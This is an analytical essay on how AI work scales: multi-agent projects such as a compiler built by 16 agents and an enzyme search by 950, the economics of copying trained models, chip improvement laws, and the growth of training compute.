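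At first the work was easy to divide, because the compiler failed many separate tests and each agent could pick a different one. Then the agents moved on to one giant task, compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Every agent ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so having 16 of them didn't help.

Carlini got the agents making progress again by changing the task. He compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed to work, the fault had to be in the files the new compiler had compiled, so different agents could look for different faults in different files. This raised Amdahl's p, the share of the work that can be done in parallel. But the method depends on having a reliable compiler to compare with, and a team building something new would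 not have an equivalent.

Carlini spent most of his own effort on checking. Near the end of the project, new features frequently broke old ones, so he added stricter automatic tests. He also assigned one agent to remove duplicate code, because language models often rewrite functions that already exist. The finished compiler still relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and the programs it produced ran less efficiently than those GCC produced with all its optimisations switched off. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler tools LLVM and Clang, was generally impressed. According to Willison's (2026) summary, Lattner thinks AI automates the writing of code, which makes designing and maintaining software more important.

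Carlini doesn't report results for one agent or a hundred, so the project doesn't give us a scaling exponent. But it shows that 16 agents can share a large job for two weeks if someone keeps the job divisible and the tests reliable.

### A DNA search by 950 agents

Searching a database is nearly ideal for parallel work, because searchers can look in different places without waiting for each other. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the result of such a search in September. CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool, first attracted attention as an odd pattern of repeats in DNA. Anthropic wanted to know whether AI could find more such oddities.

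Anthropic's search for enzymes with Claude took 949 agent sessions, 21.5 hours and 215.6 million tokens, or about 227,000 tokens per session, according to the company's technical report as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). The agents identified more than 200,000 candidate genes and narrowed them down to 20 for closer study, according to TIC's en la Web's *Anthropic descubre enzimas con Claude* (2026). *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a single agent noticed the crucial repeats by eye. Because a search like this needs only one agent to succeed, a larger team is worth having even if nearly all of its agents find nothing.

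The rest of the research didn't speed up as much. People do all of the experiments in Anthropic's laboratory, and according to the technical report, quoted in Bot Mutiny, the researchers have not shown that the enzyme is active. They also didn't know what the system does for the viruses that carry it. The search already takes only 21.5 hours, so another 950 agents could save less than a day, however long the experiments take.

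Scientists also dispute who deserves the credit. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said the finding matched research his team had been sharing with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, the team had worked on these enzymes for four years without publishing and had regularly used Anthropic's models for three. Mestre worried that the shared research had helped train later versions of Claude. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them.

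According to Anadolu Ajansı, Mestre's main question is whether Claude reached the result by its own reasoning or was guided partly by his team's work. In its announcement, Anthropic said its scientists gave "only high-level direction". According to Bot Mutiny, the technical report divides the work into a search without human intervention and a later phase in which the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote the code. The evidence made public by early October did not settle how the agent came to notice the repeats.

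If Mestre's dates are right, the agents spent 21.5 hours finding something that another group already knew. Research teams have always duplicated each other's unpublished work, and adding agents to one team doesn't prevent this. The number of agents and tokens is therefore a poor measure of how much new knowledge a search produces.

### Which coordination costs remain

Hiring and fatigue largely disappear with AI agents. Carlini's agents ran in a loop that started a new session whenever one ended, and making another copy costs so little that the subject needs separate treatment. Training is still necessary, but it no longer takes an experienced colleague away from the work, which was its main burden in Brooks's account. Unlike a human recruit, who has to learn a project only once, the agents began each of nearly 2,000 sessions on the compiler with no memory of it, and they spent significant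 time working out where things stood. Carlini had them keep detailed notes for their successors.

Teams of AI agents still face dependencies between tasks, because these come from the work itself. Merging and checking are also still necessary, though software can do more of both. Checking may even take a larger share of the total effort, since agents can produce code much faster than people can read it.

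Copies of an AI agent also have a drawback: they tend to make the same mistakes, more so than people on a team do. Suppose three advisers are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If they are identical copies that always err together, the vote is right 80% of the time, the same as a single adviser.

The same loss occurs when a team averages its members' estimates. If n estimates are equally reliable and any two of them have errors with correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

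1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

independent estimates. This is Amdahl's formula, with the correlation in place of the indivisible share of the work. At a correlation of 0.1, a hundred copies are worth 9.2 independent advisers, and no number of copies is worth more than 10. At 0.5, no number is worth more than two. Copies of a model don't give identical answers every time, because models usually choose their words partly at random, and different instructions can push them further apart. But randomness can't supply knowledge that the model lacks, so a blind spot in one copy is likely to be a blind spot in all of them. In a search like Anthropic's, where one success is enough, they would all overlook the same thing.

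An obvious remedy is to mix different models. Kim and colleagues tried 13 such mixtures on the web-search benchmark. Centralised mixed teams did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than teams using only the stronger model, and decentralised ones did only 2 points better. However, many of these teams combined strong models with weak ones, so any benefit from variety had to make up for the weaker models' lower ability. Mixing equally strong models from different companies would be a better test.

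## Copying a trained AI model

Copies of a model all run on the same numbers, so they share its blind spots as well as its skills. The strongest argument that digital systems differ in kind from human ones starts from this fact. A person's skills die with that person, and every newcomer has to learn them again, whereas a company that has trained one model can use its skills wherever it has computers to run it.

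### The argument for a difference in kind

In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton (2023) calls digital models immortal because the same model can run on physically different machines, so it survives the loss of any one of them. He contrasts this with "mortal" computation, in which a system learns to use the quirks of its own hardware, as a brain does. Its knowledge works only on that hardware and disappears when the hardware fails. A younger machine can learn to imitate the older one's outputs, but Hinton calls this slow and painful.

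Identical digital copies can also pool what they learn. Each copy processes different data and computes how to change its parameters (the model's adjustable numbers). All the copies then apply the average of these changes, so each one benefits from data it never processed. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton said that copies with a trillion parameters exchange on the order of a trillion bits. He thinks this explains how chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. Developers use this method mainly during training, whereas the agents that wrote Carlini's compiler left each other notes, much as people do.

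Sotala (2012) lists further advantages that a mind running on a computer could have in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*. If it ran 10% faster than an equally able rival, it would gain more than a month of thinking time every year. Its operators could save it in a good working state and return to that state whenever they liked. They could also modify thousands of copies in different ways, test them all and keep the ones that improved. Sotala reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that digital minds could share skills as self-contained modules, so that each would have to learn very little for itself. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) considered what claims mass-produced digital minds might have on society's resources in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*.

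AI companies already routinely copy, save and restart models, but editing them is harder. Sotala notes that several of the advantages of digital minds depend on their being easy to understand and modify, and developers don't understand today's models well enough to add or remove skills at will.

Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* applies the argument to companies in which AI does every job. Google could run a million copies of its best engineers, and it could copy whole teams that had worked well together. Copies of one AI chief executive could replace Google's 30,000 middle managers, and the original could absorb what the copies learned. Successful companies could also be copied whole, which isn't possible when the staff are people. Patel assumes AI that can do almost anything a human can, and he is only 25% sure that the picture is roughly right. He also expects almost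 no miscommunication between copies, but researchers have found a lot of it in the agent teams they have tested.

Some researchers doubt that general AI can be immortal in Hinton's sense. *Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that general AI may require software inseparable from its hardware, which would make the most capable AI as hard to copy as a brain. Hinton accepts that digital computers need a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing, and that analog hardware could use far less power. But today's leading models are all digital, and nothing in their progress since 2023 suggests that further progress will require models that can't be copied.

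### One first cost, many copies

Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Bread is rival, but a recipe is non-rival, since any number of bakers can follow it at once. A trained model resembles a recipe. Its developer pays the first cost, F, once, and then pays a running cost, c, for each job the model does. After n jobs the average cost is

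F/n + c.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* gives a rough idea of c. It estimates that a programming task that would take a software engineer an hour and cost $50 to $100 would cost $1 to $10 with OpenAI's GPT-5. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $5 per task. The average cost per task is then $1,005 after a million tasks, $15 after 100 million and $5.10 after 10 billion.

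Employers cannot spread the cost of producing one human expert over many copies in this way, because each person must be raised and trained separately. Sotala cites estimates that raising a child in the United States costs $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years, and says that it usually takes two or even three decades before a person can do productive work. Copying a trained AI model reduces the cost of adding a member (E in the growth equation for cities) to the cost of the hardware that the new copy runs on.

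The saving from spreading the first cost eventually runs out. In the example, going from 10 billion tasks to 20 billion lowers the average cost only from $5.10 to $5.05. From then on, cost scales about linearly with the amount of work. The model is non-rival, but the chips and electricity that run it are rival, because two copies can't use the same computing time. Sotala also cites the economist Robin Hanson's prediction that people would keep adding copies until the wage another copy could earn fell to the cost of its hardware.

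### How many copies a training cluster can run

The computers that trained a model can run a large but limited number of copies of it, and the number follows from two rules of thumb. Training takes about 6·N·D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result, which makes two operations per parameter. It then needs about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the model. A finished model needs only the first step, so inference takes about 2·N operations per token. (Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N then counts only those.)

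If training took T seconds, the cluster performed 6·N·D/T operations per second. A copy that processes r tokens per second needs 2·N·r. Dividing one by the other gives the number of copies:

(6·N·D/T) / (2·N·r) = 3D/(T·r).

The model's size cancels out of the formula, because a larger model also needs a larger cluster to finish training in the same time. A cluster that trains a model on 20 trillion tokens in 90 days processes 2.6 million tokens per second. Running the model takes a third of the operations per token, so the same cluster can then process 7.7 million tokens per second, enough for about 154,000 copies at 50 tokens per second each.

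Inference usually uses chips less efficiently than training does, but the formula assumes equal efficiency. A model writes one token at a time, and chips often spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. Epoch AI assumes that inference uses only about 5% to 30% of the chips' theoretical capacity. If training had used 40% and inference used 10%, the cluster could run 39,000 copies. Each copy also needs memory for the text it is working on, which makes long tasks especially demanding. The formula also assumes that the whole cluster runs copies, although a company needs compute for experiments and for training its next model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 44% of its compute for inference.

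Other omissions make the figure too low. A company may own far more hardware than it used for one training run. Developers also use extra compute after the main run to train models on practice problems.

One copy could do more or less work than one person. A copy that runs day and night at 50 tokens per second processes 4.3 million tokens a day. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, so an eight-hour day of human work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens. On tasks it can do, each copy would do the daily work of between half a person and five people, and the cluster would do that of between 83,000 and 830,000 people.

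Epoch AI used similar reasoning for OpenAI as a whole. It estimated that GPT-5 produces about 19 trillion tokens a day, and converted these into human workdays by combining the conversion based on software tasks with one based on how fast people think. This gave about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Most of the uncertainty is about how many tokens equal a day's work, so better data on chips would not narrow the range much.

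Forecasts for more advanced systems are larger. *Counting AGIs* quotes the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that companies will be able to run perhaps 100 million human-equivalents once AI reaches human level. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run a million superintelligent copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human. That forecast depends on large gains in algorithmic efficiency as well as more chips.

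Developers must also choose between running more copies and training a larger model when they get more compute. Suppose a developer uses a cluster 100 times as powerful as the old one to train a new model in the same 90 days, with ten times the parameters and ten times the data. The new cluster could run 100 times as many copies of the old model as the old cluster could, but only ten times as many copies if it ran the new model instead. If developers keep dividing extra compute this way, the number of copies of the newest model grows as the square root of compute, which is sublinear scaling.

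### Running costs and prices in 2026

Conventional software costs very little to run for one more user, and software companies commonly report gross margins (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers) of 70% to 90%. An AI company's costs rise with every token its customers use. *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026), citing figures published by The Information, reports that OpenAI had revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and spent $3.5 billion on serving customers, mainly on inference. OpenAI's gross margin was 39%, up from 33% a year earlier. Research and development, including training, cost another $8.6 billion. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that revenue had reached $10 billion by the third quarter, but that the company was still far from profitable.

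Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it filed to go public. In early 2025, its revenue was about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure (Lorica, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO*). By the second quarter of 2026, that had risen to $2.08, with revenue of $11.6 billion and compute costs of $5.6 billion (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). These costs include training, so the ratio understates what Anthropic earns from running finished models. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the gross margin on inference alone at 85%, which would be typical of conventional software (许, *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*).

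The 39% and 85% margins do not establish that Anthropic's models are cheaper to run than OpenAI's, because one covers all of a company's direct costs and the other is an analyst's measure of inference only. Margins also depend on prices. A company that charges $10 for work that costs it $1.50 has a margin of 85%. If competition forced the price down to $2.50, the margin would fall to 40%, even though the work cost the same.

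Anthropic's next quarter shows how hardware limits copying. The company's revenue per dollar of compute fell from $2.08 to $1.72, according to the research firm Sacra, and Anthropic mainly blamed $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute. Anthropic could copy its models for free, but it had to pay more for some of the machines that run them.

Over longer periods, the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen quickly. Altman, who sells AI, wrote in *Three Observations* that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. The rate varies with the task and the level of performance. Genewein and colleagues' combined estimates for hardware and algorithms suggest a slower fall of about 4.5-fold a year, if gains in training carry over to inference.

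At Altman's rate, the $5 task in the earlier example would cost 50 cents after one year and 5 cents after two. A customer with a fixed budget could then buy 100 times as much of the same work. The quantity of work the budget buys grows exponentially for as long as prices keep falling at that rate, but this calculation holds the level of ability fixed.

### More work or better work

Copying a trained model multiplies the amount of work it can do without making any copy more capable. A thousand copies of a good family doctor could see a thousand patients at once, but they still could not perform brain surgery. Customers seem to care about capability as well as volume. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came from models released since April, according to a SemiAnalysis analyst quoted by 许. If copies of an older model were a good substitute for a better one, more customers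 would presumably have stayed with the older models as prices fell. This evidence is only suggestive, because a new model may cost no more than the one it replaces.

Many copies can sometimes solve a problem that one copy usually can't. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

When p is 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of success and 500 give more than 99%. When p is one in a million, one attempt by each of the 154,000 copies gives only a 14% chance. When p is zero, adding copies doesn't help. Because copies tend to make the same mistakes, the real chances are usually lower than the formula gives.

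Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt. This is easy for a mathematical proof that a computer can check or a program with a complete set of tests, but much harder for a business strategy. A thousand copies might each propose a plan, and nobody could tell which was best until a company had tried them. Patel expects companies to spend heavily on such decisions. He suggests that Google might reasonably pay $100 billion a year to run a single AI chief executive, which would use the compute to simulate and compare strategies. The extra compute would improve its decisions only if the simulations were accurate.

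Copies of an AI model that does AI research use compute that could otherwise run experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that if the model's ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers, a company should run no copies and use the compute for experiments instead. This follows if human researchers already have more good ideas than they can test. But copies can also write the code for experiments and analyse the results, which would make them worth running even if all the ideas came from people.

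Copies can help improve the next model by producing training data for it. A million copies working on different problems may find solutions that a single copy would rarely reach, and developers can train the next model to reach them more often. This works best where a reliable test can separate right solutions from wrong ones, since otherwise the next model also learns the copies' mistakes.

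## Computer chips and other fast-improving technologies

A company can copy a trained model almost for free, but it has to buy or rent chips to run the copies. Chips are physical, and they have improved exponentially for about sixty years. Many technologies with no digital component have also improved exponentially, though usually more slowly. The improvement in chips therefore doesn't prove that digital technology is free of the limits on physical things, though people often cite it as proof.

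### Moore's law

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many electronic components, mostly transistors, which act as tiny switches. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, asked how many components a chip should have to make each one as cheap as possible. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) explains that adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but also lowers the share of chips that work. The number that made each component cheapest was then about 50. It had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected it to keep doubling for ten more years and reach 65,000 by 1975. He based this forecast on a line drawn through only five points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*.

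Complexity did keep doubling about every year. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into its causes. The largest chips had 20 times the area, and finer lines fitted 32 times as much into the same area. The remaining factor of about 100 came from cleverer designs that wasted less space. Little wasted space was left, and Moore thought designers could gain at most another factor of four. He therefore predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. Larger chips and finer lines alone would have given a doubling every 1.7 years, which supports his prediction. People now usually call the two-year doubling Moore's law.

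### Dennard scaling

Smaller transistors were also faster and used less power, for reasons that the IBM engineer Robert Dennard worked out in the 1970s. Suppose engineers divide every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by 1.4. Each transistor then takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on a chip, and each can switch 1.4 times as fast. The power a transistor uses is proportional to

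C·V²·f,

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V the voltage and f the switching frequency. C falls by a factor of 1.4, V² falls by a factor of 2 and f rises by a factor of 1.4, so each transistor uses half as much power. The new chip has twice as many transistors, runs 40% faster and gives off no more heat than the old one.

Real chips did get hotter. According to the National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012), manufacturers kept the voltage at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s, and power density continued to rise even after they began lowering it. Designers had also raised frequencies faster than smaller transistors alone would have allowed.

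Dennard scaling ended in the mid-2000s. Engineers struggled to get the voltage below about 1 volt, and the insulating layer inside each transistor leaked current once it was less than seven atoms thick, according to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026). If the voltage stays fixed, shrinking transistors doesn't reduce the power each one uses, so twice as many transistors give off twice as much heat. The Shape of Code dates the end of rising clock speeds to 2007, while MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a survey from an AI research institute, puts the break in the trend at 2004.

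Manufacturers kept adding transistors, but used them to put several processors on a chip instead of making one processor faster. Until then, almost any program ran faster on a new chip, but now a program sped up only to the extent that its work could be divided among the processors, a limit known as Amdahl's law. The arithmetic in AI models is unusually easy to divide, so AI developers lost less from this change than most programmers did.

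### Price and performance up to 2026

Some other exponential trends in computing have also slowed. The capacity of chips for DRAM, the main type of computer memory, quadrupled every three years for two decades, but only doubled between 2006 and 2010. Hard-disk prices rose after floods in Thailand destroyed factories in October 2011, and MIRI found that prices stayed fairly flat afterwards. Computations per dollar still grew exponentially at the time of the survey.

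AI chips have kept improving. Rahman found in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that performance rose by 36% a year because of more transistors, better manufacturing and designs specialised for AI. Epoch AI estimated that performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation and weighted by spending on each chip, grew by about 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. This is a short record, and most of the spending went to one company, Nvidia. Both rates are far below the 4.5-fold yearly growth in training compute, so developers must have got most of that growth by using more chips or running them for longer.

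Over a much longer period, computing has improved faster than exponentially. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, studied six measures of storage, data transmission and calculation, five of which went back to the nineteenth century. Statistical tests rejected a plain exponential for all six because doubling times had shrunk. A hyperbola and two exponentials joined at a break both fitted better, but the data could not show which was right. Moore's law may therefore describe one period of fairly steady exponential growth within a longer trend, whose growth rate has risen in the past and could rise or fall in future.

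### Do digital technologies improve faster?

Exponential improvement is common outside computing. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) examined 28 areas of technology and found that an exponential in time fitted all of them well. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) collected costs for 62 technologies, including beer and chemicals, and concluded that information technologies are "not special" in the type of curve they follow. The rates differ, and the table converts some of those that *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) estimated from a similar collection.

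| Technology | Years of data | Change in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | 20 | −44% | 1.2 years |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% | 1.4 years |
| DRAM memory | 37 | −36% | 1.5 years |
| Laser diodes | 13 | −30% | 1.9 years |
| Polyester fibre | 13 | −11% | 6 years |
| Solar modules | 34 | −10% | 7 years |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 20 | −4% | 17 years |
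| Milk (US) | 79 | −2% | 35 years |
| Nuclear electricity (US) | 20 | +14% | Cost rose |

Computer hardware is among the fastest-improving of the 66 technologies in the collection, but DNA sequencing, which depends on chemistry as well as computing, has improved faster than all of it. The sequencing record is short, though, and its yearly swings are about as large as the average yearly fall in cost. Solar modules contain no software and improve much more slowly than transistors, but a watt of solar capacity cost 2,330 times less in 2013 than in 1956, after inflation. Thirteen of the 66 technologies, including petrol and sugar, showed no statistically significant improvement. Coal, which Farmer and Lafond discuss separately, has had no clear price trend in 150 years.

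A far larger comparison covers 1,757 areas of technology, which together contain 97% of American patents from 1976 to 2015. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, estimated the rate k in the formula

performance = constant × e^(kt)

for each area. The average was 19% a year, and more than 60% of areas were below 12.5%. Integrated circuits, at 36.5%, double their performance every 1.9 years, and only 201 areas were faster. By the classification in the study, 106 of those 201 belonged to computers and communications, a category with just 174 areas in all. About 61% of the areas in that category therefore beat chips, compared with about 6% of all the others. The 20 fastest areas all involved software. The slowest included candles, handles and hammocks.

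These numbers strongly favour digital technology, but they are predictions from patents. Researchers had measured improvement rates in only 30 areas, where technologies improved faster if their patents were more central in the network of patent citations. Singh and colleagues used this relationship to estimate the other rates. It has hardly been possible to check the relationship for software, because long-term measurements are rare. The highest estimate, 229% for managing computer networks, would mean a nearly tenfold improvement every year, while the fastest measured rate was 65%. The estimate for magnetic storage is only 19.5%, although the cost of hard disks fell much faster. The ranking of broad categories is more believable than any single figure.

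MIRI quotes a claim from *The Second Machine Age* that batteries have not improved exponentially because they are chemical devices, not digital ones. The patent method gives batteries and fuel cells an improvement rate of 13.3% a year, about the same as combustion engines. If that estimate is right, batteries do improve exponentially, but their performance doubles only about every five years.

### Why some technologies improve faster

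Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, offer an explanation that does not depend on whether a technology is digital. Inventors create new ideas by combining existing ones, and each success adds to the stock available for the next combination. The stock therefore grows exponentially, at a rate K, and every industry can draw on it. How much an industry gains depends on two properties of its products:

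improvement rate = K·b/d.

Here d is the number of parts that a change to one part affects, including the part itself. An idea succeeds only if it improves the whole product, which is less likely when a change affects many parts. In the model, the number of successful ideas grows as the stock of ideas to the power 1/d. If the stock grows 100-fold, the number of successful ideas grows 100-fold for a product with d = 1, but only 10-fold for one with d = 2.

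The other property, b, is the scaling exponent that relates performance to the size of the parts. Halving the dimensions of a transistor doubles its speed and fits four times as many into the same area. A chip therefore does eight times as much computation in the same volume, so b is 3. Larger engines work better because they lose less of their heat through their surface, but doubling an engine's dimensions at most doubles its power per unit of volume, so b is at most about 1.

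Parts that handle information can also affect each other less than parts that carry power. The parts of an engine have to withstand each other's heat and force, and designers often make one part do several jobs to save weight. Moore drew a similar distinction within electronics in 1965, expecting integration to change digital circuits far more than analog ones because some analog components need volume to store energy.

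The model may also explain why chips became harder to improve after 2004. When speed stopped rising, halving a transistor's dimensions gave four times the computation instead of eight, which lowers b from 3 to 2. Heat also made the parts of a chip affect each other more, since a busy region could limit activity in neighbouring regions. On this account, digital technologies improved quickly because they could process information with very little energy, and they lost part of that advantage when energy began to matter.

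The evidence for the formula is still thin. Chips have improved about seven times as fast as combustion engines, but the difference in b explains only a factor of three. Basnet and Magee say a proper test would need reliable exponents for at least ten technologies. They also have to assume that inventors make more attempts as the stock of ideas grows, because otherwise the exponential growth would not last.

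Exponential improvement can also stop for a long time. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) shows 18 plateaus across 11 technological records, after periods of progress that lasted 20 years on average. AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye and deliberately collected such cases, so the examples don't show how common plateaus are. Singh and colleagues argue that S-curves usually describe a single component or company, and that the technology as a whole keeps improving as new designs replace old ones. Computer chips fit this argument, because computations per dollar kept growing after clock speed had stopped increasing.

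### Wright's law

Moore's law relates cost to time, as if progress came with the calendar. In 1936 Theodore Wright related it to experience instead. He found that the cost of building an aeroplane of a given design fell as a power of the number built:

c = c₀·Q^(−w),

where c is the cost of one unit, Q is cumulative output (all the units made so far) and c₀ and w are constants. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so cost falls by the same percentage each time. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost of launching a kilogram into space has followed this law closely, with w = 0.34. That is a fall of 21% for every doubling of the total payload launched, in an industry about as physical as any.

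Wright's law becomes Moore's law if output grows exponentially, by the same substitution that earlier turned a power law in compute into exponential growth. If cumulative output grows at the rate g, so that Q(t) = Q₀·e^(gt), then

c(t) = c₀·Q₀^(−w)·e^(−wgt),

and cost falls exponentially over time at the rate w·g. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979.

Solar modules show why it matters whether cost falls with production (Wright's law) or with time (Moore's law). Their cost has fallen by about 10% a year, and Nagy and colleagues estimate that production doubles roughly every three years. If Wright's law is the cause, each doubling cuts the cost by about a quarter. If production doubled only every six years, cost would then fall by about 5% a year, whereas under Moore's law it would still fall by 10%. A government that wants cheaper solar power could therefore speed up the decline by buying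 more panels under Wright's law, but not under Moore's law.

Nagy and colleagues tested these and four other laws by fitting each one to the data up to some past year and using it to forecast later costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. The two are hard to tell apart because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. Magee and colleagues prefer Moore's law for long periods in which designs change. When they used patents to measure effort, a power law fitted fewer than half of their 28 areas well, and performance grew exponentially even where the number of patents did not.

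Lower prices can also cause higher production, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. The Second World War provides better evidence of how production affects cost, because governments suddenly ordered far more weapons for reasons unrelated to their price. Singh and colleagues cite a study of American military products from that period that attributes about half of the fall in costs to growing experience and half to the passage of time.

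### The growing effort behind Moore's law

Neither law counts the researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide growth into two factors:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* found that doubling chip density every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Density kept growing at about the same rate, so research productivity, which the paper defines as growth per researcher, must have fallen 18-fold. That is a decline of about 6.8% a year, as The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reported. The paper found similar declines in other industries.

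On a log chart of chip density, none of this is visible. The line is straight because the number of researchers rose about as fast as their productivity fell. A rough calculation shows how much the extra researchers may have mattered. Over 42 years, density doubled 21 times, which is growth of about 2 million-fold. Suppose that research gets harder as chips get denser, and that the same relationship would have held with fewer researchers. The figures then imply that productivity falls roughly as density to the power −0.2. With a constant number of researchers, density D would have followed

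dD/dt = k·D^0.8,

which is nearly the equation for the growth of companies, whose exponent was 0.85. Density would have grown only about a thousandfold in the same 42 years, and its doubling time would have lengthened from two years to almost eight.

Critics object to how Bloom and colleagues measure productivity. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions the expectation that a fixed number of researchers will produce exponential growth. After 25 doublings, the next one adds 32 million times as much density as the first, so it is hardly surprising that it takes more people. An OECD discussion gives the example of American maize. From 1980 to 2008, research effort stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels an acre each year. Growth slowed in percentage terms, so Bloom and colleagues would count this as falling productivity, while some critics would say that ideas had not become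 harder to find.

Whether chip research became more or less productive depends on the measure. Percentage growth per researcher fell 18-fold, but the number of transistors added to each square millimetre per researcher rose more than 100,000-fold. Neither measure is wrong, and economists would need to know what denser chips are worth to choose between them. Whichever measure they choose, the industry still needed many more researchers to keep the doubling time at two years.

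This seems to conflict with the comparisons across technologies. Singh and colleagues found that the number of patents in an area, their stand-in for research effort, explains only about 2% of the variation in improvement rates. But, as with cities, comparing different technologies cannot show what would happen to one of them if its researchers left. Although hammocks would not improve as fast as chips even with as many engineers, chips would probably not have kept improving at the same rate with only as many engineers as they had in 1971.

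Chip factories have also become more expensive. In 2011, Nagy and colleagues cited an estimate that the cost of a factory doubles every three years. At that rate it grows tenfold in a decade, so anyone who extrapolates Moore's law is also assuming that companies will keep funding new factories.

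## Data centres, power and money behind AI

To build a larger model, developers need chips, buildings to put them in, electricity to run them, and money to pay for all of it long before customers pay them. Training compute has grown exponentially because companies have kept multiplying these inputs, so a limit on any of them also limits AI.

### The growth of training compute

Epoch AI found in 2024 that the compute used to train notable models had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, and it summarised this and several related trends as growth of 4 to 5 times a year. Among the largest models, growth slowed to about 4.2-fold a year after 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that the slowdown came because early researchers had used much less hardware than they could have, so they could increase it quickly until they needed large clusters of their own.

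Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The largest training run known to Epoch AI by mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, and took about 5×10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3×10²³ in 2020, so the record grew about 4.3-fold a year. Companies have revealed little about their training runs since early 2025, so outsiders can't be sure that the trend held in 2026.

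Epoch AI also split the growth since 2018 into three parts. Each year developers used 1.69 times as many chips per run, ran them for 1.53 times as long, and used chips that were 1.41 times as fast. On a log scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. The growth can also be split into spending and chip performance per dollar. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar about 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these give 5.2-fold annual growth, close to the measured 5. Higher spending therefore appears to account for about three-quarters of the growth and better chips for a quarter, although the two rates cover different years.

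Training runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer that starts a very long run is stuck with the algorithms it had at the start. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. On current trends, the largest runs will reach that length around 2027. If developers did nothing to compensate, growth in training compute would then fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year.

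### A forecast for 2030

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) examined whether the computation used to train AI models could physically keep growing fourfold each year until the end of the decade. That growth would lead to a training run of 2×10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4. The table shows the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

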